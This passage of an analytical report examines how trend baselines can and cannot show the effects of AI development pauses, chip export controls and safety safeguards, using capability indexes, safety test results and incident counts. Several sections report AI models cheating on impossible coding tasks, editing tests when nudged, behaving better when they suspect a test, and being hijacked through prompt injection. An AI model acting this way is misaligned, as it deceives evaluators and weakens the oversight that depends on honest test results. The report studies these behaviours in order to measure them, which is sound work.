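The METR objection that matters most for trend analysis is that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. People might still set the direction while AI wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results. Showing that a model cannot replace researchers would not rule this out, so the pace of progress still needs to be measured. METR recommends tracking how much computing power it takes to reach a given result (algorithmic efficiency) and how much is spent on the various inputs to research. These could change before a new model changes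 the index.

Anthropic had privately shared some results from its capability index with METR. METR considered them, together with other internal information, meaningful evidence that the risk was lower. The two organisations' agreement also let Anthropic veto publication of the review. METR reports no redactions and says it wants to limit that veto in future.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* treats the Mythos Preview result as much more important than Anthropic does. Its title matches the steeper of the slopes it cites, since two months at 67.4 points a year equals 8.6 months at 15.7 points a year. The figures in the Opus 4.7 card imply a slightly smaller jump. If Opus 4.6 was on the old line, Mythos Preview was about 8 points above it, or roughly seven months of normal progress. Either way, two months is a very short period for estimating a rate.

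### A placebo test on Epoch's record scores

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, tracks the best score from any developer. Its 2026 data insight on how long GPT-4 held the lead includes the record scores since that model's release in March 2023. The record rose by 1.1 points in the year to March 2024, 18.0 in the next year and 13.0 in the year to March 2026.

We can use these figures for a small placebo test. Suppose an evaluator had wrongly believed that governments paused AI development in March 2024 or March 2025, and had projected either the latest yearly rise or the average of all rises up to then.

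| Placebo date | Next year's rise | Gap from the latest rise | Gap from the average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 18.0 | +16.9 | +16.9 |
| March 2025 | 13.0 | −5.0 | +3.5 |
| Average size of gap | | 11.0 | 10.2 |

The imaginary pause in 2024 would have seemed to make progress sixteen times faster. The imaginary pause in 2025 would have seemed to slow progress by more than a quarter compared with the previous year, but to speed it up compared with the average. With only these two placebo dates, even a large real effect in the following year could not have a p-value below 1/3.

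The same three figures give an average rise of 10.7 points a year, with a standard deviation of 8.7. If the yearly rises are independent and normally distributed, the 95 per cent margin around a forecast for the next year is about 43 points in either direction, so a year with no progress would fall well within it.

One reason for the uneven rises is that a record moves in steps. GPT-4 was a large advance, and the first year starts just after it, so that gain counts towards the previous year and the first year shows little rise. Starting the years in a different month would change all three rates. Progress on the record is likely to look slow for a while in any evaluation that begins with an impressive new model. The scores also come from a later edition of the index, so this test is somewhat easier than one that uses only the scores available at each date.

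Statistics based on all the leading models show the trend more clearly than three yearly totals. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fits two lines to data up to December 2025 and finds that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. That implies the annual rate increased from about 8 points to 15. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

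Progress was probably faster after 2024 than in the year before, since both later yearly rises were more than ten times the first. The date and size of the change are less certain, because GPT-4's long lead flattens the earlier trend line and a breakpoint found by searching the data needs a stricter test than one chosen in advance. But the rate since the break has been fairly steady, so it is a better baseline for a pause in 2026 than an average that includes 2023.

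Epoch's 90 per cent speed-up is nearly the same ratio as the low end of Anthropic's range, but the two figures describe different events. Anthropic tested whether progress in its own models had sped up again by April 2026, whereas Epoch found a break two years earlier across all developers. Anthropic's earlier trend line already includes most of the faster period that Epoch found.

### METR's doubling times

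METR measures capability by the length of the tasks AI can do. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. It also gave three estimates of how long the horizon takes to double, based on data from different starting years. To project a horizon forward, an analyst uses:

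horizon after t days = current horizon × 2^(t / doubling time)

Because growth compounds, a modest difference in the doubling time becomes a large difference after a year.

| Data used for the trend | Doubling time | Projected horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

Suppose a government had restricted AI development at the start of that year, and the horizon had reached 37 hours by the end. The restriction would seem to have cut the final horizon by 60 per cent if the baseline were the trend since 2024, and to have had no effect if it were the trend since 2023. If the baseline were the trend since 2019, progress would seem to have sped up, with a final horizon nearly twice as long as expected.

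The window since 2024 matches recent conditions best but contains the fewest models. An evaluator should therefore report all three windows, unless they have a reason, apart from the result itself, to think conditions changed in a particular year.

Corrections to the measurements can matter as much. In March 2026 METR fixed a modelling problem, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Suppose the trend since 2024 covers two years and the full reduction applies to the newest model but not to the oldest. The current horizon then falls from 320 to 256 minutes, the doubling time rises from 88.6 to about 92 days, and the projection for a year later falls from 93 hours to 66. If a correction like this came after a pause and was applied only to the new results, it would look very much like a slowdown.

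By May 2026, METR regarded measurements of time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks, because too few of them were that long. All three projections are above that limit, so even an evaluator who knew the right doubling time could not have used those tasks to tell reliably which path AI had followed.

### How long would a pause have to last to be visible?

At 14 points a year, stopping all progress for two weeks would leave Epoch's index about 0.5 points lower than it would otherwise have been. The next table gives the loss from longer stops, assuming progress then resumes at the old rate.

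| Length of a complete stop | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5 |
| Six weeks | 1.6 |
| Three months | 3.5 |
| Six months | 7 |
| One year | 14 |

A stop would have to last more than four months to put scores 5 points below the trend, which is the size of the false slowdown in the 2025 placebo test. Anthropic's intervals for its latest models extend 4 or 5 points in either direction, so even a three-month stop would be hard to distinguish from an error in a single score. Averaging over more releases after the stop would remove some of this error, but waiting for them would give other influences more time to affect the trend.

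The pauses of 2026 were much more limited. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that the pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for deployment. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind remained on hold until 28 August. Other research continued, and so did work at other companies.

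The loss of 0.5 points is closer to an upper limit than to a likely effect. OpenAI could have used some of the idle computers for other experiments, and researchers could have planned their next training runs more carefully. If another company was about to set the next record, the pause would not have affected the frontier. But the pause could have delayed progress by more than two weeks if it disrupted later work.

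Timing makes the index even less useful here. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest training run, and Epoch recorded a new high score of 167. The index therefore rose after the pause, but this is weak evidence about the pause's effect, because most of the work on a model happens long before its release. Any effect would be more likely to appear in later models, but by then Anthropic had announced its own delay of at least six weeks and OpenAI had delayed training again.

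A company could learn much more about how its pause slowed its work by looking at its own plans. If it had recorded when each training run was due to start and how much computing power the run would use, it could compare that schedule with what happened. This assumes that the company would otherwise have met its schedule, which is often optimistic, but it does not require detecting a half-point difference in an index that has risen by anywhere from 1 to 18 points a year.

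### Chip export controls and the Chinese lag

Export controls are a longer-lasting attempt to slow AI development than a two-week pause, so they should be easier to evaluate. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it tightened the rules to cover chips that manufacturers had redesigned to comply with the original limits. The usual measure of success is how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. In a January 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged about seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months.

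These figures show that Chinese developers have stayed behind, but not how far behind they would have been without the controls. The series starts after the first restrictions, so it has no earlier trend to extend. Without the controls, the seven-month lag might have been three months, or it might still have been seven, because American companies also had more money and an earlier start. A narrowing lag would not prove that the controls had failed either, since it might have narrowed faster without them.

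The result also depends on whether the gap is measured in points or months. At 8 points a year, roughly Epoch's rate before its 2024 break, a seven-month lag is a gap of 4.7 points. At 15 points a year, the same lag is 8.8 points. An evaluator who measured the gap in points would conclude that China had fallen further behind, perhaps because of the controls, even though the lag in months had not changed.

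The strongest evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers comes from how the controls work. Training large models takes many advanced chips, and developers who cannot buy them have to use weaker ones, rent computers abroad or train smaller models. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. His statement is useful because he is in a position to know, but it does not show how many months of delay the restrictions caused.

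Companies targeted by export controls can also adapt. DeepSeek trained the models that made it famous in early 2025 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Chinese companies have also stockpiled chips, developed their own and found ways to train models with less computing power. The effect of the controls can therefore grow as old stocks become outdated or shrink as companies adapt, and a single change in the trend's level or slope would describe neither pattern well.

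American developers are an unreliable comparison group because chip export controls affect them too. Chips that cannot go to China may be easier for American companies to buy, which would widen China's lag even if Chinese progress stayed the same. The lag could also widen if American companies sped up because they feared Chinese ones were catching up.

The problem is similar when one company pauses and its rivals serve as the comparison. Suppose a pause cuts a company's progress from 14 points a year to 10, a true loss of 4, and its rivals would otherwise have continued at 14. If the rivals become more cautious and slow to 12, the comparison gives a loss of only 2. If they try to catch up and speed up to 16, it gives a loss of 6. In that case the pause may not slow progress at the frontier at all, which is what matters to people who worry about the overall pace of AI.

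A company that delays its next model could also slow rivals that use its models in their own research. Anthropic prohibits outside companies from using its models to develop competing frontier models, and it added measures to Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, that make the model less useful to them for this purpose. Such restrictions reduce one kind of spillover, but research ideas and staff still move between companies.

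## Can a trend baseline show that AI misbehaviour has fallen?

People usually judge whether AI systems are behaving better by comparing safety test results for successive models or counts of reported incidents over time. Developers control the test conditions, but these may not resemble real use. Incidents happen in real use, though many never become public.

### Four Claude models on one test

Anthropic tests how often each new Claude model helps with requests it should refuse, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. It runs the test once on the bare model and once with the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives on Anthropic's consumer site. The September 2026 system card has results for several recent models. The projection in the next table is a straight line through the first three models' results.

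| Model, in order of release | Harmful requests it helped with, no system prompt | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Projection for the next model | 3.95% | 1.91% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |

Suppose Fable 5.1 had come with a new safeguard. Both columns describe the same underlying model, but they would lead to opposite conclusions about the safeguard. Without the system prompt, the failure rate is 1.4 points above the projection, so the safeguard seems to have done harm. With the prompt, the rate is 1.4 points below, so the safeguard seems to have prevented three quarters of the failures.

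Both conclusions also depend on treating three product lines as a single series. With the system prompt, Fable 5.1's failure rate is almost the same as Fable 5's. The apparent improvement comes from comparing Fable 5.1 with Opus 5, the model just before it, which did poorly. The settings also differ, because Fable 5.1 always uses extended reasoning before it answers, whereas the results for some other models average runs with and without it.

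Even if the models were comparable, three data points would be too few for a reliable projection. The 95 per cent margin around the second projection is about 3 percentage points in either direction, so it extends below zero. Four models also give only three model-to-model changes, far too few to estimate how strongly rates persist.

Anthropic traces most of the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 without the system prompt to requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one case it refused to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, but Anthropic still counted them as failures because it had deliberately chosen strict grading. A more lenient grader might have found a smaller rise.

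### Tests that change between models

A longer series would have to combine results from several system cards, and the tests change between them. Anthropic notes that its figures for older models differ from those it first published because it routinely updates its evaluations. In September 2026 it also replaced its test of whether models help with online influence campaigns. Partial help towards a harmful goal now counts as a failure, so a model's failure rate could rise even if its behaviour stayed the same. Anthropic had earlier added harder safeguard tests for Opus 4.6 and updated its surveillance tests for Sonnet 5.

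Published results can also be wrong. In May 2025, Anthropic gave incorrect figures for a test in which Claude faces impossible programming tasks, and did not correct them until August. An evaluator who used those figures to start a trend line in June would have had the wrong starting point.

Running some models on both versions of a test can link the two. Suppose an old model fails 4 per cent of the time on the old version and 6 per cent on the new one, and a new model fails 5 per cent of the time on the new version. The new model's estimated rate on the old version is then:

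5 × 4/6 = 3.3 per cent

The new model is better than the old one, although comparing its 5 per cent with the published 4 per cent would have made it look worse. The method assumes that the change in the test affected both models' rates in the same proportion, and each further link adds error.

### Rates close to zero

Many safety tests now produce very few failures, or none. If a model fails at a true rate of p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an approximate upper limit for the true rate:

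upper limit = 3/n

A model that never fails in 1,000 trials could have a failure rate of 0.3 per cent. On a service with a million sessions a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day. If two successive models both have no failures in testing, the second could be much better or much worse than the first.

Repeating the same prompts makes a test look larger than it is. Anthropic tests Claude's coding agent with 61 malicious requests, each run 10 times. If the agent refused every time, the upper limit on its rate of compliance would be 0.5 per cent for 610 independent runs, but 4.9 per cent if the ten runs of each request always had the same result. The true limit would probably be between the two.

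Monitoring real use gives much larger samples, but the published figures may be too imprecise to show a trend. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview and its earlier versions had tried to get around restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. In September it gave the same upper limit for similar behaviour by Mythos 5.1. Because both figures are upper limits, the true rate could have risen or fallen tenfold between the two reports.

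Suppose an evaluator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a safeguard has halved a rare failure rate p, using a test at the 5 per cent level. The number of independent outputs needed before and after the safeguard is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p + p/2)/(p/2)² = 47/p

If the rate is 0.01 per cent, detecting the improvement takes 470,000 outputs from before the intervention and another 470,000 from after. A company could collect that many from its users, but a test with a few thousand prompts would almost certainly miss the improvement.

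### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it suspects that someone is testing it. If it never misbehaves in those cases, then:

measured rate = rate when unsuspecting × (1 − share of tests it suspects)

If models never misbehave when they suspect a test, and the share of tests they suspect rose from 10 to 29 per cent, the measured rate of misbehaviour would fall by 21 per cent even if their behaviour in the other tests did not change.

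Anthropic's study of Mythos Preview's internal activity found signs in 29 per cent of transcripts that the model was considering whether it was being tested. Anthropic had not applied the method to earlier models, so it could not say whether the share had risen. Mythos Preview openly remarked on being tested about 30 per cent more often than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributes this mainly to more refusals and different wording.

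To check whether a model behaves better when it recognises a test, researchers can suppress the internal signals associated with that recognition and run the test again. Anthropic did this in its checks on Mythos Preview. If the model misbehaves more with the signals suppressed, the original test probably made it look safer than it is, although the suppression may also affect its behaviour in other ways.

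### When general ability moves the score

Safety scores can also improve simply because models become more capable. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. A developer could therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. More recently, Anthropic credited Mythos Preview's better behaviour partly to changes in training and partly to the more powerful model's "increased capacity for discernment".

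An evaluator can try to subtract the effect of capability. Suppose that, among earlier models, violations fell by 0.4 per 1,000 sessions for every extra point on a capability index. A new model has had new safety training, scores 5 points higher than its predecessor and commits 3 fewer violations per 1,000 sessions. Based on the earlier trend, the higher score accounts for 2 of those 3, so the evaluator would attribute the remaining reduction of 1 to the new training.

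This correction may be too large, because developers usually improve safety training and capability at the same time. Better safety training may have caused some of the earlier fall of 0.4 per point, in which case the correction attributes too much improvement to capability. An evaluator needs the correction to judge whether the training worked, but a customer who wants to know whether the agent breaks fewer rules can use the uncorrected figure.

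Greater capability can also make the remaining failures more harmful. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview took reckless actions less often than earlier models, but that those actions tended to have more serious consequences. If a new model takes half as many such actions per session but each does three times as much damage on average, the damage per session rises by 50 per cent.

More capable models do not always do better on safety tests. Two measures of cheating by coding models point in different directions. One is Anthropic's test with impossible tasks, where the honest response is to report the problem. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of them and Opus 4.6 on 45 per cent. When told not to cheat, Mythos Preview cheated on 20 per cent and Opus 4.6 on 37.5 per cent. If each figure came from 40 independent attempts, the difference between the models without that instruction would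 be well within the margin of error.

Cursor, a company that sells AI coding software, compared models' scores on programming benchmarks under standard and stricter conditions. It found that cheating was far more common with newer, more sophisticated models. On one benchmark, Opus 4.8's score fell from 91 to 82 per cent under the stricter conditions. GPT models did not show the same increase. Cursor competes with the companies it tested, but it reported that its own model had the largest gap on another benchmark, which makes the result more believable. Both tests may be right, because a model can become more honest about impossible tasks while getting better at finding existing solutions to possible ones.

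### What incident counts measure

The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports about harm involving AI, in which editors combine several reports of the same event into one incident. According to Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Such a count depends on three things:

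reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

If reported incidents rise by 50 per cent while use doubles, and the share of incidents that are reported stays the same, incidents per use fall by 25 per cent. If that share instead rises by a quarter, they fall by 40 per cent. The database contains no measure of use, so its counts alone cannot show whether AI has become safer to use.

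Even with data on use, the evaluator would have to choose whether to measure total incidents, incidents per user or incidents per task. Suppose incidents rise by 50 per cent while the number of users grows by 20 per cent and the number of tasks triples. Incidents per user rise by 25 per cent, but incidents per task fall by half. The rate per task is a better measure of how an AI system behaves, whereas the total matters more to a government assessing how much harm it has to deal with.

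Anthropic ran into this problem with Mythos Preview. The model was less reckless than its predecessors in tests, but the company saw more incidents. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to wider use and partly to worse behaviour by early versions of the model.

The share of incidents that get reported is hard to estimate. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny. Journalists cover only some incidents, and not all of those reach the database. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, so an evaluator often cannot tell whether a particular company's safeguards reduced incidents.

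The editors' own research also affects the count. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes how reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search for earlier cases there. Of the 148 incidents the database added between May and July 2026, Atherton classed 25 as political, and 14 of those concerned Kosovo. If a government had introduced a rule against political deepfakes that spring, the extra research would have more than doubled the count used to judge it. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harms occur.

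Delays in adding incidents can create the opposite error. Some of the incidents added in those three months had happened years earlier, and several from late July missed the cut-off for the roundup. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) also warns that the database's figures for past years keep changing. Suppose 100 incidents happen every month, but editors add only half within three months. If the evaluator compares the three months since a safeguard began with earlier months whose records are complete, incidents will appear to have fallen by at least half, even if the safeguard did nothing. The evaluator can avoid this by comparing the counts for recent months with the counts for earlier months as they stood after the same delay.

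Incident totals also mix very different problems, from robotaxi accidents to deepfake scams. In 2025, reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell, while reports of harmful interactions with chatbots rose. Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022. Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech and his colleagues have built a tool that uses a language model to sort incidents by type and severity. This makes it easier to match a safeguard with the harm it should prevent, but they have not yet fully validated the tool.

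### The limits on Grok's image editing

Companies often add safeguards after a public scandal, when the count of incidents is unusually high. In late December 2025, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok let people create sexualised images of real women and children. Booth cites an outside estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. In January 2026, xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

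The estimate of 6,700 dates from before these limits. Judging their effect would require a second count made in the same way, and even a large fall would have several possible causes. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok altogether, and publicity may have attracted some users who then lost interest as the story faded.

Falling attention is a more plausible explanation for such a drop than regression to the mean. The spike followed a specific software change rather than a run of bad luck, and Grok would probably have kept accepting these requests until xAI changed it again. But people might have lost interest and made fewer of them.

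Counting requests separately from responses would help show how much Grok's behaviour changed. Suppose users made 10,000 such requests an hour before the limits and Grok fulfilled 6,700 of them. Afterwards they made 4,000 requests an hour and Grok fulfilled 1,340. The number of images fell by 80 per cent, but the share of requests fulfilled fell only by half, from 67 to 33.5 per cent. The rest of the drop came from users making fewer requests. The limits may have caused some of that decline too, since people who expect a refusal may stop asking.

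Outsiders usually cannot see how many requests users make. They can send the same test requests before and after a change, which shows whether the block works but not how many images people are still making. Atherton's roundup also lists a report that on 30 January Grok generated images after users asked it to unredact photographs of women and children. That suggests the limits left gaps, but a single incident does not show how common the problem was.

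### Testing the same model with and without a safeguard

The simplest way to avoid relying on a trend is to run the same model with the safeguard on and off. Anthropic does this for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. One of its safeguards is a set of probes that look for such instructions. Gray Swan, a security-testing company, used an automated attacker to make 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The next table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning.

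| Model, in order of release | Without probes | With probes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 75% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 70% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 85% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 78% |

A trend through the first column would be useless as a baseline. Going by its last three values, attacks became 30 times more successful in a few months, but the first value is higher than all three. Comparing the columns gives a much clearer answer, since the probes stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on every model.

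The size of the benefit depends, however, on whether successes are counted by attempt or by scenario. The attacker succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 31 of the 40 scenarios without probes and in 18 with them, a reduction of only 42 per cent. The scenario count matters more if attackers can keep trying. Very low rates remain hard to compare. With extended reasoning off, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 0.20 per cent of the time with probes and 0.15 per cent without them, a difference of about four successes in 8,000 attempts, which could easily be chance.

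These rates do not apply directly to real use. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, and few real attackers could practise so closely on their target or make so many attempts unnoticed. But Gray Swan trained the attacker against earlier models and did not adapt it to the new ones, and someone who studied the probes might find ways around them. The test also leaves out any changes in users' behaviour, such as giving a protected agent access to more sensitive files.

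Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should always publish results both with and without safeguards. In July 2025 they found that most leading companies reported only one or the other. Without both, readers may not be able to tell whether a model looks safe because its safeguards work or because it knows too little to be dangerous, in which case the same safeguards might fail on a more capable successor.

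Bowen and colleagues tested four models that are now old. One of them, GPT-4o, answered 70 to 75 per cent of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry correctly and complied with about half of the dangerous requests. Another, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered only 45 per cent correctly and complied with fewer than 15 per cent. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they substituted questions harmless enough to avoid refusals. Their results therefore cannot show how much the safeguards reduced compliance, which is a good reason for developers to run the full comparison themselves.

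### Randomising within an agent's work

An AI agent may make dozens of decisions during a task, and a safeguard can help with some and get in the way of others. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing at random, at each eligible decision, whether to intervene. In one experiment, an agent handled orders for simulated shop customers. Each time it proposed an action through one of its software tools, a computer chose with equal probability to carry out the action directly or send it to a stronger model for review.

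As in any randomised trial, the simplest estimate of a review's effect is the average outcome after reviewed decisions minus the average after unreviewed decisions of the same type. Sawarni and colleagues make this estimate more precise by adjusting for what happened earlier in the task. The estimate measures the effect of one extra review when later reviews remain random. Reviewing every decision of a given type can have a different effect, because an early review may change what the agent does next. Estimating that effect from the same data requires a model with stronger assumptions.

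They checked this model with GPT-5 nano, one of the two agents they tested. They used 2,280 randomised runs to predict how much nine review policies would improve the agent's success rate compared with no reviews. They then tried each policy in 456 new runs. All nine policies helped, and the measured gain was within the predicted 95 per cent interval for eight of them.

The method can also identify when an agent is most likely to break rules. In another experiment, a coding agent had up to six attempts at a problem. After each of the first five failures, it randomly received either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. After the first failure, the message raised the share of tasks with a violation by 3.3 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.6 to 6.1). After the fifth, with one attempt left, it raised the share by 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9).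 The intervals overlap, so the difference between the two effects is uncertain, but a company with limited money for monitoring might start with agents that are running out of attempts.

These experiments used small models on benchmark tasks. Sawarni and colleagues point out that the effects may be smaller for more capable agents or appear at different points in a task. The method also assumes that one run does not affect another, which may be false if agents share a memory or exchange messages. To study rare violations, a company would need very many runs, and it could not responsibly leave half of the most dangerous actions unchecked. It could still randomise between its existing safeguard and a stronger one.

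### Staggered rollouts

A company can measure a safeguard's effect on real use by introducing it to randomly chosen groups of customers at different times. Suppose it divides customers into three groups and counts violations per 1,000 sessions. Group A gets the safeguard in week 2 and group B in week 3. An unrelated update to the agent in week 3 increases violations.

| Week | Group A | Group B | Group C |
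|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 24, with safeguard | 29 | 29 |
| 3 | 28, with safeguard | 28, with safeguard | 33 |

Comparing groups within each week gives a reduction of 5 both times. The update affected all three groups, so it cancels out in this comparison. Group B's count fell by only 1 when it received the safeguard, so comparing it only with its own past would make the safeguard look nearly useless.

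A staggered rollout gives little evidence about long-run effects, because the comparison ends once every group has the safeguard. A three-week rollout would miss attackers who take two months to find a way around the safeguard. It could also overstate the benefit if attackers move from protected customers to unprotected ones. The comparison counts only violations the company detects, so the protected groups may look worse if the safeguard also finds violations that used to go unnoticed. The company should therefore use the same check on all groups, separate from the safeguard, such as a manual review of randomly chosen sessions.

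Keeping a small random group of customers without the safeguard for longer would show whether the benefit lasts. But those customers would stay exposed to the misbehaviour, which is easier to justify for minor rule violations than for actions that could cause serious harm.

### Pre-AI and post-AI reference points

None of these tests shows what level of risk a new model should be compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines how developers measure marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to a baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

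Suppose that a criminal group would have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in a particular attack without AI, and that each of five generations of models adds 4 percentage points. With the fifth generation, the chance is 30 per cent. The increase in risk attributed to that generation is 20 percentage points if it is compared with having no AI, but 4 if it is compared with the fourth generation.

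| Comparison for the fifth generation | Chance of success on that baseline | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI | 10% | 20 points |
| Post-AI, with four generations available | 26% | 4 points |
| Earlier trend | 30% | 0 points |

If a developer allowed each new model to add up to 5 points of risk, all five models would pass against a post-AI baseline, even though together they triple the chance of a successful attack. The paper warns that every model may appear incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. A trend baseline allows even more risk, because the usual increase counts as normal.

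There is still a good argument for using the post-AI baseline to decide on a single release, because the decision should depend on what that release would change. If criminals can already get the same help from another company's model, withholding a new one may prevent very little harm. But the argument is weaker if the existing models might be withdrawn or restricted, and every developer can use it to justify matching what the others have released.

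The pre-AI baseline measures the total increase in risk, but no single developer can control it. The baseline may also become harder to estimate as fewer people work without AI or remember older methods. The paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. In the example, a limit of 15 points above the pre-AI level would allow three generations and stop the fourth, even though the fourth adds no more risk than the first.
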